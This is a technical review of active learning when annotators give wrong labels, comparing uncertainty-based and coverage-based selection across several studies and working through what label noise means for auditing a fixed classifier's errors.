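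Both of these experiments concentrated wrong labels much more than Uy did. If 20% of all labels are wrong and concentrated in one region, most labels in that region can be wrong, and the model then learns the wrong class there. Uy's limit of one half rules this out on average. The location of wrong labels can therefore matter, but these experiments don't support the idea that the boundary is the worst place for them.

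Uy's control is also a fairly weak test of whether the location of wrong labels matters. Uncertainty sampling chose the items in both conditions, so most labels in both came from near the model's boundary. The control compared the conditions only at 120 labels and matched the share of wrong labels on average over the seeds, not within each run. Uy therefore concludes only that the control did not detect a general extra penalty for location, and does not treat the two kinds of noise as equivalent.

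### Better on one measure, worse on another

The most surprising result came from MAGIC with correct labels, where uncertainty sampling raised balanced accuracy but lowered average precision. It also lowered the share of gamma rays the model accepts when only a small, fixed share of background events may get through.

Balanced accuracy depends only on which side of a threshold each item falls. Average precision depends on the whole ranking. To calculate it, go down the list from the most to the least signal-like item, note the share of true signals so far each time a true signal appears, and average these shares. The two can move in opposite directions, as an invented example with four signals (S) and four background events (B) shows. Each model accepts the four items before the slash:

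| Model | Ranking | Balanced accuracy | Average precision | Signals accepted before the first background event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | S S B B / S S B B | 50% | 0.82 | 2 |
| B | B S S S / S B B B | 75% | 0.68 | 0 |

Model B sorts more items correctly, but its top-ranked item is background, so a user who can't tolerate any background would get two signals from model A and none from model B.

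MAGIC's intended users are closer to that position. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *MAGIC Gamma Telescope* (2007) says that accepting a background event is worse than missing a gamma ray and that simple accuracy is "not meaningful" for these data. It gives limits of 1% to 20% on the share of background events accepted. The limits are strict because real telescopes record far more background than the simulated dataset contains. If background outnumbered gamma rays by 100 to 1, a model that accepted half of the gamma rays and 10% of the background would accept 20 background events for every gamma ray it accepted. Accepting 1% of the background instead would reduce that to two.

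A likely reason for the reversal is that such a strict limit puts the threshold among events to which the model already assigns a high gamma-ray probability. Uncertainty sampling selects few of these because it favors events with probabilities near one half. But the evidence at the strictest limit is coarse, because each test set contained 1,338 background events and a 1% limit lets through at most 13. Uy also treats these secondary measures as descriptive and did not correct them for multiple tests.

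Ramirez-Loaiza and colleagues (2017) found the same kind of trade-off in *Active learning*, which compared common strategies using two types of classifier and several measures. Gains on one measure often came at the expense of another. *Is margin all you need?* (2022) reports from that study that margin sampling did better on accuracy, while random selection did best on AUC, the chance that a random positive item ranks above a random negative one. Changing only the measure could therefore affect the result of a comparison of strategies under label noise.

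### What carries over to an audit

Exposure to label noise carries over directly to a two-class audit, since every wrong label there hides a real error or creates a false one. A model in training can partly make up for a wrong label with correct labels on similar items, but in a simple audit each label alone decides one case. The advantage that remained at 30% noise in Uy's experiment therefore gives an auditor little reassurance. If 20% of the selected items are real errors and the oracle mislabels 30% of all items, 63% of the reported errors are false.

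The location of the wrong labels affects which kind of mistake the auditor gets, but not how many results are wrong. If the oracle's mistakes are independent of the model's, a wrong label is as likely to hide an error as to create one on items where the model is wrong half the time. On items where the model is wrong 5% of the time, 95% of the wrong labels create false errors. The same number of wrong labels therefore hides more real errors and creates fewer false ones on hard items than on easy items.

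An auditor's expected exposure to wrong labels depends on whether people and the model find the same items hard. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) compared the uncertainty of eight image classifiers with disagreement among human annotators. For single models, the correlation was 0.24 to 0.35 on small photographs of animals and vehicles, and 0.41 to 0.55 on facial expressions. All eight models agreed with each other on 78% of the animal and vehicle photographs that divided the annotators.

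These correlations are weak to moderate, but they still leave room for a good deal of exposure. Singh and Pakrashi measure human disagreement on a scale from 0 to 1 and give its average for all images and for those with a mean model confidence above 0.95. The average for the remaining images follows from these figures:

| Images | Human disagreement, confidence above 0.95 | Human disagreement, other images |
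|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.057 | about 0.17 |
| Facial expressions | 0.156 | about 0.33 |

Annotators disagreed two to three times as much about the images that the models were less sure of. Disagreement doesn't always mean a label is wrong, but a list of uncertain items would probably have a higher rate of label noise than a random one. It would also contain more real model errors. Among the facial expressions that divided the annotators, most of the models were wrong on 36% of the images where the models disagreed with each other, compared with 9% of those where they all agreed.

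Annotation times provide similar evidence. In an experiment in *dopanim* (2024), a collection of photographs of easily confused animals, people had taken almost a second longer to label the images chosen by uncertainty sampling than randomly chosen ones. This suggests that the images were harder, although slower answers are not necessarily less accurate.

An auditor may not be able to predict exposure from simple properties of the items. Uy's simulated difficulty comes entirely from the measurements in the data. But in the study of sentence pairs by Chew and colleagues, ambiguity predicted annotators' mistakes, while sentence length and overlap in wording hardly did. Uy recommends measuring the mistakes in the labels actually collected instead of relying on the noise rate for the whole pool. An auditor would do this by having a trusted expert relabel a random sample of the selected items.

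An auditor of the telescope classifier also has to decide which errors matter before comparing strategies. The auditor would care most about background events that the model confidently classifies as gamma rays, and uncertainty-based selection reaches those last.

The experiment has no clustering-based or coverage-based strategy, so it can't show whether spreading labels over the pool reduces exposure. Uy's formula suggests it would if the chosen items were about as difficult as the pool on average, but a method that favours outliers might pick harder items. Uy also did not count the errors found in a fixed model, so the experiment does not test the condition under which a list with fewer errors but cleaner labels yields more true detections.

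Uy also names several broader limits. The experiment covers only one type of model and three datasets, all with two classes and numerical measurements. The noise is simulated and may not resemble real annotators' mistakes, and the original labels, which the experiment treats as correct, may contain errors. Choosing the regularization from a few dozen labels is unreliable, particularly at the smallest budgets. Uy fixed the analysis plan after pilot runs that checked the implementation, but did not register it publicly beforehand. The noisy runs end at 120 labels, and only an extension with correct labels, on the Breast Cancer dataset alone, continued to 400.

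## Clustering and coverage methods when labels are wrong

Uy compared uncertainty-based selection only with random selection. Strategies that spread their labels over the pool should cope better with wrong labels, because they do not seek out hard items and they choose by similarity rather than by the confidence of a model that has learned from the wrong labels.

Sinha, Ebrahimi and Darrell (2019), in *Variational Adversarial Active Learning*, found some support for the second reason. They used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and gave 10%, 20% or 30% of the training images the label of a related class. Core-set and their own method, which picks images that look unlike those already labelled, performed about as well relative to random selection as they had with correct labels. But the test included no uncertainty-based strategy. The paper also describes core-set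 as measuring distances in the trained model's feature space, so wrong labels can still affect its choices. Sinha and colleagues expect every strategy to converge to random selection as noise increases.

One 2025 experiment tests coverage-based selection with very few labels and up to 80% noise, and another compares entropy, core-set and BADGE directly. Both measure how well a model performs after training on the labels, not how many of a fixed model's errors the labels reveal.

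### One label for a whole neighbourhood

*Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator*, by Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall, builds on ProbCover, which repeatedly labels the input whose ball contains the most inputs not yet covered. Suppose a pool contains three separate groups of 60, 40 and 35 similar comments, each of which fits in one ball. ProbCover labels one comment from each group, from largest to smallest. After the first choice, the other 59 comments in the largest group count as covered, so the search does not return to them.

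ProbCover selects comments without using the oracle's answers, so a wrong label cannot lead it to request another label from the same group. If the label for the first comment is wrong, it misrepresents 60 comments, and there is no other label from the group to check it against. Taking only one label per neighbourhood keeps the number of labels low but makes each wrong label more harmful.

### Reopening the neighbourhood

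To address this, Shafir and colleagues' Noise-Aware Active Sampling uses a filter to divide the labels collected so far into trusted and suspect ones. ProbCover then treats only the neighbourhoods of trusted labels as covered. The search cannot choose an input whose label is suspect again, but it can still choose that input's neighbours. In the example, if the filter marks the first label as suspect after two choices, the third choice is another comment from the group of 60 instead of one from the group of 35.

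The method has the annotator label a neighbour instead of relabelling the same input, because an annotator who has mislabelled an item once will probably mislabel it again. The filter runs after every batch, which contains as many inputs as there are classes. Smaller batches would correct mistakes sooner but require more runs of the filter.

The main experiments use two filters, both of which work on an embedding learned without labels. The simpler one trains several classifiers on different parts of the labelled set and flags any label that fewer than half of them predict. The other adapts the area under the margin method. While a linear classifier trains, the filter repeatedly measures how far the score for an item's given label exceeds the highest score for any other label, and adds up these margins. Correct labels tend to have larger totals because they agree with the labels of similar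 items. To set a threshold, the filter also assigns randomly chosen inputs to an invented extra class, so their labels are known to be wrong. It accepts a real label only if its total exceeds 80% of the totals for the invented class.

On CIFAR-100 with uniform noise, the adapted filter estimated the noise rate fairly well with as few as two correct labels per class, whereas the original method flagged most labels as suspect. At 80% noise, though, the adapted filter sometimes flagged nearly all of them. Shafir and colleagues therefore add an option that returns at least 10% of the flagged examples, chosen at random, to the trusted set.

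Difficulty-dependent noise can also make the search spend much of its budget in a region that is hard to label, because the labels there keep looking suspect. ProbCover normally counts each uncovered input as 1. A weighted version counts those near a suspect label as 1 − q̂, where q̂ is the share of labels that are suspect. In the example, one of two labels is suspect, so the group of 60 counts as about 30, and the search labels the group of 35 first.

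Shafir and colleagues looked for such regions in CIFAR-100N, a version of CIFAR-100 labeled by people, in which 40.2% of the labels are wrong. They predicted whether each label was wrong from the 20 most similar images and were right about 65% of the time. They compare this with the 50% they would expect if the wrong labels were spread evenly. But predicting that every label is correct would be right 59.8% of the time. The wrong labels do seem to cluster, but less strongly than the comparison with 50% suggests.

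### Results from 20% to 80% noise

Besides CIFAR-100, the experiments used ImageNet-50, a set of 64,000 training images in 50 classes. Shafir's thesis, also titled *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator*, lists the noise rates:

| Kind of noise | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 20%, 50%, 80% | 20%, 50%, 80% |
| Class-dependent | 40% | 20% |
| Labels from people | 40.2% (CIFAR-100N) | not tested |

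To create the class-dependent noise, the researchers trained a network briefly and copied its pattern of confusions between classes. They trained both a neural network from scratch and a linear classifier on the embedding under uniform noise, but only the linear classifier under the other kinds of noise.

The budgets need some care, because the paper measures them by the expected number of correct labels per class. A noisier oracle therefore supplies more labels. For four correct labels per class on CIFAR-100, the budgets are:

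| Noise rate | Labels bought | Expected wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 400 | 0 |
| 20% | 500 | 100 |
| 50% | 800 | 400 |
| 80% | 2,000 | 1,600 |

Keeping the number of correct labels the same makes it easier to see how wrong labels affect training. It does not show what happens when someone can collect only 400 labels in total, correct or not.

Shafir and colleagues report that the repair improved ProbCover across different kinds and rates of noise. They plot each strategy's lead over random selection, averaged over five runs, but don't give the accuracies as numbers. With the labels from people, the weighted version generally did best, but only by a small margin. The repair also helped core-set and MaxHerding, another coverage-based method, under 50% uniform noise on CIFAR-100.

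The repaired ProbCover did better even though the researchers used the filter to remove suspect labels before training for every strategy, so cleaner training data does not seem to explain all of the gain. With a perfect filter, it kept its lead at all three noise rates on CIFAR-100 and at 50% noise on ImageNet-50. When the researchers held the number of training labels constant, the lead narrowed but remained in most cases. For the networks trained from scratch, part of the gain may be unrelated to noise, because the repaired method also shrinks the radius once nothing is left to cover, and this change alone improved those networks considerably.

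The repair was harder to apply to Clothing1M, about a million pictures from shopping websites with an estimated 38% wrong labels. The filter did not estimate the noise rate accurately, so the researchers supplied it. An auditor with a new oracle usually has no reliable noise rate to supply. The researchers also waited to start the repair until the expected number of correct labels per class reached four, and they trained on all the labels because this worked better than discarding suspect ones.

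The high noise rates are also less severe than they sound. With 100 classes and 80% uniform noise, an item still gets its correct label 20% of the time and each wrong label 0.8% of the time, so the labels of a few similar items can reveal the right class. With two classes, labels that are wrong half the time carry no information.

Shafir and colleagues do not discuss how margin, entropy or BADGE performed when labels were wrong. They cite earlier findings that uncertainty-based selection works better with hundreds of labels per class and that selecting typical items works better with only a few. Their experiments show that wrong labels hurt coverage-based selection and that part of the damage can be repaired, but they do not show that coverage-based selection tolerates wrong labels better than uncertainty-based selection does.

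### Noise that follows the model's own uncertainty

*Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues, 2025) presents OLAS, a method that chooses which items to label and which annotator should label each one. The paper compares OLAS directly with several standard strategies, including entropy, BADGE and k-center, the greedy version of core-set.

Each simulated annotator has an accuracy score a, drawn between 0.5 and 0.95. Each item has an entropy e, calculated from the current model's probabilities and capped at 1. Two formulas combine these into a noise score ε. The milder one is

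ε = e(1 − a)

The more severe one uses h = 0.4e + 0.3 and has two parts:

- for e up to 0.5: ε = (1 − a^(2h))^(1/(2h))
- for e above 0.5: ε = 1 − [1 − (1 − a)^(2(1 − h))]^(1/(2(1 − h)))

A label is wrong whenever ε is at least 0.2 and right otherwise, so ε is not the probability of an error. With an accuracy of 0.75 and an entropy of 0.6, ε is 0.15 under the mild formula and about 0.30 under the severe one. The same annotator therefore always labels such an item correctly in the mild simulation and incorrectly in the severe one.

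The formulas imply the following noise rates for two classes if every accuracy between 0.5 and 0.95 is equally likely and annotators receive items at random:

| Model's confidence in its prediction | Wrong labels, mild formula | Wrong labels, severe formula |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0% | 2% |
| 95% | 0% | 29% |
| 90% | 0% | 48% |
| 80% | 22% | 67% |
| 70% | 38% | 76% |
| 50% | 47% | 83% |

The mild formula keeps correct labels in the majority even for the hardest items. The severe formula makes most labels wrong for items on which the model's confidence is below about 89%. With two classes, a model trained on such labels learns to predict the wrong class.

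The five datasets concern heart disease (270 patients), radar signals from the ionosphere (351), sonar echoes (208), spam (4,601 emails) and forest types (50,000 plots in seven classes). The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positives the model finds. A score of 1 is perfect, and random guessing gives about 0.5 with two classes of equal size. These are the average scores under the mild formula, with annotators assigned at random:

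| Dataset | Random | Entropy | k-center | BADGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | **0.404** | 0.364 | 0.376 | 0.366 |
| Ionosphere | 0.907 | 0.915 | **0.918** | 0.381 |
| Sonar | **0.718** | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.698 |
| Spam | 0.904 | 0.879 | 0.896 | **0.915** |
| Forest types | 0.396 | 0.388 | **0.398** | 0.354 |

Under the severe formula, the scores were:

| Dataset | Random | Entropy | k-center | BADGE |
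|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.230 | 0.205 | 0.235 | **0.265** |
| Ionosphere | 0.099 | 0.108 | **0.140** | 0.129 |
| Sonar | **0.302** | 0.179 | 0.286 | 0.130 |
| Spam | 0.230 | 0.143 | 0.219 | **0.382** |
| Forest types | 0.006 | **0.009** | 0.005 | 0.006 |

Ahadi and colleagues write that random selection beat entropy on every dataset under the mild formula, although their figures show entropy slightly ahead on Ionosphere. They attribute entropy's losses to the fact that it picks items that are harder to label, while random selection divides its labels between easy and hard ones.

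The k-center results fit this explanation. K-center scored higher than entropy on all five datasets under the mild formula and on four under the severe one. Most of the gaps under the mild formula are small compared with the variation between runs, but the gap on the spam data is not. However, k-center beat random selection on only two of the five datasets under either formula. Spreading the labels avoided the extra exposure of entropy sampling but had no consistent advantage over random selection.

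BADGE's results are erratic. It had the highest score of the four on the spam data under both formulas, but on Ionosphere under the mild formula it scored 0.381 while the others scored above 0.9. Ahadi and colleagues attribute this to their adaptation of BADGE for decision trees, which uses the raw measurements instead of features learned by a network. Another possible cause is that they ran BADGE separately, with its own random draws. Only five annotators labelled the Ionosphere data, so drawing a less accurate group could have lowered the score sharply.

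All four strategies failed under the severe formula. Ahadi and colleagues conclude that diversity alone is not enough when noise is high, whether the diversity comes from distances, as in k-center, or from gradients, as in BADGE. This follows from the noise rates above, because a strategy that spreads its labels over the whole pool still collects many wrong ones if 29% of the labels are wrong even where the model is 95% confident.

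### How far the simulation is from real annotators

The simulation is close to a worst case for entropy sampling because the same number determines both which items the strategy selects and which items the annotators get wrong. In the image data that Singh and Pakrashi analysed, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and human disagreement was at most 0.55. In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, where uncertainty was less closely tied to label errors and every item's noise rate stayed below one half, uncertainty sampling still beat random selection on average.

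Linking the simulated annotators' errors to the current model may also create a feedback loop. Wrong labels can make the model less certain, which raises the entropy of the remaining items, and the simulated annotators then mislabel more of them. Real annotators would not create this loop, since a radiologist, for example, does not get worse at reading X-rays when a model's confidence drops.

OLAS scored between 0.376 and 0.949 across the two formulas, far above the other methods in most comparisons. On the spam data, it reached 0.949 under both formulas, while entropy sampling reached 0.879 under the mild formula and 0.143 under the severe one. But OLAS accepts a pairing of annotator and item only if ε is at most 0.2, which is also the threshold at which labels become wrong, so it received almost only correct labels. Ahadi and colleagues acknowledge that the two thresholds coincide. The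 OLAS scores are therefore better read as an indication of what correct labels would achieve.

The order changed in an experiment with music clips in ten genres, which drew partly on answers from 44 paid online workers. The workers were right 73% of the time on average. They had labelled few of the possible worker-clip pairs, so a model fitted to their answers supplied most of the labels. In that model, too, uncertain items were more likely to get wrong labels, but whether a particular item got one was random. With workers assigned at random, entropy sampling had the highest final score (0.671) despite its greater exposure to wrong labels, followed by BADGE (0.666), k-center (0.654) and random selection (0.650).

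Another test used Ford's warranty claims, with 36 classes and annotators simulated with the mild formula. The four strategies scored between 0.094 and 0.099, a range too small to show that either family is better.

### What the budget changes

Clustering is therefore only sometimes more robust to wrong labels than uncertainty-based selection. Strategies that spread their labels don't seek out hard items, which matters when most labels on those items are wrong. But they can depend heavily on single labels, and neither k-center nor BADGE coped with the severe formula. Uncertainty-based selection kept its advantage in Uy's experiment and with the music clips, where hard items had more wrong labels but correct labels were usually still the majority.

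The two 2025 studies also used very different labelling budgets. Shafir and colleagues studied a few correct labels per class. In the five-dataset comparison, Ahadi and colleagues labelled about 70% of each training set over ten rounds. The final selections ranged from 120 sonar echoes to 28,000 forest plots. Any two 70% selections from the same training set share at least 57% of their items, so the final scores probably understate how much the strategies differ at smaller budgets.

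A larger budget helps against wrong labels only if most labels are correct. Suppose there are two classes, all the comments in a neighbourhood belong to the same one, and the oracle's mistakes are independent. With 20% noise, the majority of five labels is wrong only 6% of the time, compared with 20% for a single label. With 60% noise, the majority of five is wrong 68% of the time, which is worse than a single label.

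The best selection strategy depends on the labeling budget even when all labels are correct. *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning* (2026) attributes this to a change in what limits the trained model as labels accumulate. Coverage often works best at low to middle budgets. Selecting typical items helps while the model's uncertainty is still unreliable, and uncertainty-based selection refines the decision boundaries.

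Much of this reasoning does not apply to an audit, because the audited model has already finished its training.

### The missing comparison in an audit

We found no study that varies label noise in an audit of a fixed model and counts true and false detections for both uncertainty-based and clustering-based selection. *DQS*, an anomaly-detection study, likewise reports no known earlier work on mislabelling in its field.

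*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) reports the closest experiment on a fixed model's errors. It searched for groups of images on which a vision model does badly, using attributes assigned by CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In a test with synthetic data, nine yes-or-no attributes, alone or in pairs, defined 162 groups, of which about 30 were weak. With good attribute labels, three versions of the search found practically the same weak groups as a search with perfect labels. With very noisy labels, one version found only the few groups with the clearest errors. The groups it reported were mostly weak, but it missed many others. Another version found considerably more of the weak groups.

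The noise in that experiment affected which group an image was assigned to, not whether the model had classified it correctly. Wrong attribute labels put images in the wrong groups, which makes the groups' error rates appear more alike. For example, a model might be wrong on 40% of the images in one group and 10% of the rest. If 30% of the images assigned to that group do not belong there, its apparent error rate falls to 31%. The experiment also did not compare ways of choosing which images to label.

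An auditor can at least estimate how wrong labels affect a coverage-based audit. Suppose ProbCover labels one comment in each of 500 neighbourhoods, the model is wrong throughout 50 of them, and the oracle has 10% uniform noise over two classes. On average, the auditor reports 45 real error clusters and 45 false ones. If the auditor then labels one more comment in each of the 90 reported neighbourhoods and keeps only those where the second label also contradicts the model, about 40 real clusters and 5 false ones remain. This second round uses 90 labels and doesn't find the five clusters that wrong labels hid in the first round. Finding those would require labelling more comments in neighbourhoods where the oracle and the model agreed.

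An auditor could use Shafir and colleagues' filter to choose some of those neighbourhoods, but this carries a risk that does not arise in training. The filter flags labels that don't fit those of similar items, and this can include correct labels on items the model confidently gets wrong. If the embedding places a white dog among white cats, the filter may flag the correct label "dog" when the mistake is the model's prediction of "cat". An auditor who deletes flagged labels would miss such errors, so it is safer to keep the reports and label more of the neighbours.

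## Labels from real crowd workers, and asking more than once

Most of these experiments simulated their annotators. The test of OLAS, for example, used a formula to determine which labels would be wrong. In *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected labels from real people, whom they hired through the freelance platform Upwork and paid 4 cents per text. Each worker labeled 3,000 texts and could abstain when unsure.

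| Texts | Classes | Workers | Average accuracy | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 4 | 10 | 74.1% | 3.4% |
| Complaints about financial products | 6 | 10 | 78.6% | 7.9% |
| Film plots, by genre | 4 | 9 | 56.5% | 3.0% |

These noise rates are far above the 10% in the comment audit. They also vary widely between workers, whose accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 to 24 percentage points. Workers tended to confuse similar classes, most often labeling technology news as business news, complaints about prepaid cards as complaints about bank accounts, and comedies as dramas.

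Some crowds are less reliable. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) had to discard the answers of 23 of 41 crowd workers, which raised the cost of 100 usable labels from about $41 to $93. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowd workers passed an attention check meant to be easy.

### Eight strategies with the same workers

Totakura and colleagues trained a language model on 500 correctly labelled texts, then gave each strategy ten rounds, each with a budget of 100 points, to add labels from a pool of 2,500. A label cost from 1 point for the least accurate worker to 10 points for the most accurate. These prices were simulated, and the real workers were all paid the same.

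Random selection, entropy, core-set and BADGE chose only the texts, and a random worker labelled each one. CEAL and ImpOr also chose the one worker who should label each text. The last two methods, ActiveLab and Incremental, could have several workers label the same text.

No strategy produced the most accurate model on all three datasets. ActiveLab, Incremental and ImpOr did best on news, and ActiveLab did best on complaints. On film plots, Incremental came first and ImpOr last. Totakura and colleagues conclude that asking several workers tends to work better than looking for the single best one.

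The evidence for this is fairly weak. On news, none of the three leaders was significantly better than random selection (p = 0.08 to 0.13), and the model's accuracy hardly changed over the ten rounds. On film plots, Incremental's lead over core-set was not significant either (p = 0.10). With 28 pairs of strategies to compare on each dataset, one or two p-values would also fall below 0.05 by chance.

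An auditor can learn more from the labels than from the trained models. The paper reports how many texts each strategy selected per round and how many of them got a correct label. The remaining share, with a wrong label or none, works out as follows:

| Strategy | News | Complaints | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 29% | 28% | 43% |
| Entropy | 34% | 33% | 50% |
| Core-set | 25% | 30% | 46% |
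| BADGE | 29% | 27% | 43% |
| CEAL (one chosen worker) | 53% | 19% | 18% |
| ImpOr (one chosen worker) | 72% | 68% | 53% |
| ActiveLab (several workers) | 64% | 58% | 56% |
| Incremental (several workers) | 23% | 28% | 26% |

Entropy sampling collected more bad labels than random selection on every dataset, so real people find uncertain items harder. The difference was only a factor of about 1.2, compared with 4 and 2.4 in the earlier worked examples. With two classes and these noise rates, an entropy-based list would need an error density only 4% to 14% higher than that of a random or core-set list, depending on the dataset, to find as many real errors. In the comparison of 15 metrics, entropy's density was almost four times that of random selection. The factor of 1.2 might be different for a fully trained model, whose uncertain items may differ.

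The table also gives reason to doubt that re-labelling helped because it made the labels cleaner. ActiveLab produced the best model on complaints although fewer than half of its texts had a correct label. CEAL had the cleanest labels on complaints and film plots but did not produce the best model on either. An auditor of the film plots would still have preferred CEAL, which obtained 14 correct labels per round, compared with 11 for random selection and 3 for Incremental.

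### Mistakes that every worker makes

Asking several people helps only if they make different mistakes. Totakura and colleagues counted the texts that every worker got wrong and those that every worker got right. The table compares these counts with the most one would expect if the workers' mistakes were independent, given their average accuracy:

| Texts (of 3,000) | All wrong | Expected | All right | Expected |
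|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 89 | under 0.01 | 272 | 150 |
| Complaints | 36 | under 0.01 | 671 | 271 |
| Film plots | 16 | 1.7 | 19 | 18 |

One of the 89 news items reports that currency traders expect the dollar to fall. Nine workers called it business and one called it sport, but the dataset's label is world news. Many readers would agree with the nine, so some of the 89 may be mislabeled in the dataset. If the dataset is right, more votes make an auditor surer of a wrong conclusion. When the model correctly predicts world news, all ten workers disagree with it, and the auditor counts an error that does not exist. When it wrongly predicts business, nine workers agree with it, and the auditor misses the error. The 89 make up 3% of all the news items, so no vote among these workers can have an error rate below 3%.

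The same pattern appears when workers label photographs. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), Wei, Zhu and colleagues had three crowd workers sort each of 50,000 small photographs into one of ten classes. Single labels were wrong about 18% of the time and majority votes about 9%. If the mistakes had been independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes, the majority would have been wrong only about 6% of the time. The published percentages also imply that all three workers chose the same wrong class for about 240 photographs, compared with three or four under the same assumptions.

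Kohli expresses this loss as an effective number of independent votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of voters and φ is the average correlation between their mistakes. Ten people judging pairs of sentences gave the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, while the panel of nine language models gave the equivalent of about two. The human estimate treats people as interchangeable, so it reflects some items being harder than others, but not any misreading that particular groups of people share.

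People who consult a language model may adopt its mistakes. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) notes that measures such as disabling copy and paste reduce crowd workers' use of language models but do not end it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that models scored significantly higher when the reference labels came from people who had seen a model's suggestions, so such labels would hide errors in an audit.

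Weighting the votes can help with some kinds of mistake. The Dawid–Skene method uses the pattern of agreement between workers to estimate each worker's error rates for each class, without needing the right answers. In a simulation with three labels per item and class-dependent mistakes, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found that the method recovered 88% of the true labels, compared with 79% for a simple majority vote. The method can fail when voters make the same mistakes, because it treats agreement as a sign of accuracy. On one of Kohli's datasets, it was slightly less accurate than a majority vote of the nine models (70.7% against 72.0%).

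### Re-labelling while a model learns

A cheaper approach is to ask again only about suspicious labels. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (Al Forhad and Shi, June 2026) does this with a single annotator. In each round, the method selects new images by smallest margin, then rechecks the images already labeled. It passes the network's internal features to a support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes by the widest possible gap. An image becomes a candidate for a second label if it lies close to that classifier's boundary or if its label fits badly with the labels of similar images. The method gives more weight to closeness to the boundary at first, and later to how badly the label fits. It can ask about the same image up to three times.

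The main experiments used 30% uniform noise, including in the starting labels. All methods had the same total labelling budget, so each repeated label meant one fewer new image. In the later rounds, accuracy on handwritten digits was 95%, compared with 88% when the images to re-label were chosen at random. The figures were 74% and 69% for clothing images, and 47% and 43% for small photographs. On the digits, the advantage was minimal at 10% noise and clear at 50%.

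Al Forhad and Shi also tested noise that swaps similar digits, such as 1 and 7. After 50 rounds, accuracy was 70% without re-labelling, 74% with random re-labelling and 85% with their method. ActiveLab reached 84% and was ahead of their method in some earlier rounds, so the choice between these two methods mattered less here than using either one instead of re-labelling at random.

The theoretical argument assumes that repeated mistakes are independent. It uses a Poisson formula, which describes counts of rare events, to calculate the chance that an item is still wrong after k labels. At 30% noise, the formula gives 0.3% for three wrong labels, but the probability that three independent answers are all wrong is 0.3³, or 2.7%. The simulated annotator also answers independently each time, so the experiments leave out the repeated misreadings that Shafir and colleagues try to avoid by asking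 about a neighbour.

With human labels, the gains from targeted re-labelling were smaller. *Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) compared ways of dividing 12,000 labels among training items for language tasks. Taking the majority vote of three labels on each of 4,000 items gave the worst models on every task, behind labelling 12,000 items once. Labelling 10,000 items once and then collecting two more labels for each of the 1,000 most suspicious did about as well as single labels or slightly better. On judging pairs of sentences, the average scores were 56.9 for majority votes, 58.7 for single labels and 59.1 for the best targeted version.

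### Asking again in an audit

Repeated labels may be worth more in an audit than in training, because other labels cannot make up for a wrong one. The calculations below are original, and they assume two classes and independent answers. If each label is wrong with probability q, the majority of three is wrong with probability

3q² − 2q³

This turns 10% noise into 2.8%, 20% into 10.4% and 40% into 35.2%, so voting helps least where the labels are worst.

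Repeated labels also reduce the number of items the auditor can examine. Take the earlier list with an error density of 0.30, a budget of 500 labels and 10% noise. Four procedures compare as follows:

| Procedure | Items examined | True detections | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label per item | 500 | 135 | 35 |
| Three labels per item | 167 | 49 | 3 |
| Two more labels for each reported error | 298 | 80 | 4 |
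| One more for each reported error, and a third if the two disagree | 350 | 93 | 5 |

In the third procedure, the first label differs from the model's prediction on 34% of items. Each item therefore needs 1 + 2 × 0.34 = 1.68 labels on average, and 500 labels cover about 298 items. These include 89 real errors. The first label reveals 80 of them, and the two extra labels overturn fewer than one of those. The first label also creates 21 false errors, and the extra labels remove all but 4.

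The last procedure gives the same majority label for every item with fewer answers, because a third answer cannot change the majority when the first two agree. Dorner and Hardt (2024) mention this rule in *Don't Label Twice* as a way to make repeated labelling more competitive.

Asking crowd workers two more times about each reported error loses 55 true detections and avoids 31 false ones. This is worthwhile only if avoiding a false report is worth more than about 1.8 times as much as finding a real error, or 1.4 times with the cheaper procedure. Single labels are therefore better for a developer who can dismiss a false report at a glance, while the extra labels are worth paying for if the developer would spend a day on each report.

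This balance depends heavily on the error density. At a density of 0.02, single labels give 9 true and 49 false detections, while requesting two more labels for each reported error gives about 7 true and 8 false. Rechecking is then worthwhile if the harm from a false report is more than 4% of the value of finding a real error. Because few predictions are wrong, there are few reports to recheck, and most of them are false.

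Rechecking also gives up fewer true detections when errors become rarer further down the list, as they usually do in a list ranked by uncertainty. In the first example, suppose the density of errors falls from 0.30 to 0.10 after the first 298 items. Single labels on all 500 would then give only 99 true detections and 39 false ones, and the break-even penalty for a false report would drop from 1.8 to about 0.5.

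At 40% noise, rechecking does little to improve the reports. With a density of 0.30, single labels give 90 true and 140 false detections. Collecting two more labels for each reported error gives 39 true and 47 false detections, so more than half of the reports are still false.

Shared mistakes make rechecking less effective even at 10% noise. If every annotator mislabels the same 3% of items, as with the news articles, and the other mistakes are independent, the majority of three labels is wrong on 4.4% of items instead of 2.8%. Collecting two more labels for each reported error then leaves about 8 false detections instead of 4, and six of those 8 would remain no matter how many more labels were collected.

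Dorner and Hardt prove that, with a large enough budget, collecting one label per item gives an auditor the best chance of picking the more accurate of two binary classifiers. Taking the majority of three labels per item widens the expected gap between the classifiers by a factor of at most 1.5, while labelling three times as many items improves precision by √3, or about 1.7. The result can fail if wrong labels systematically favour the worse classifier, and it does not cover estimating a classifier's exact error rate.

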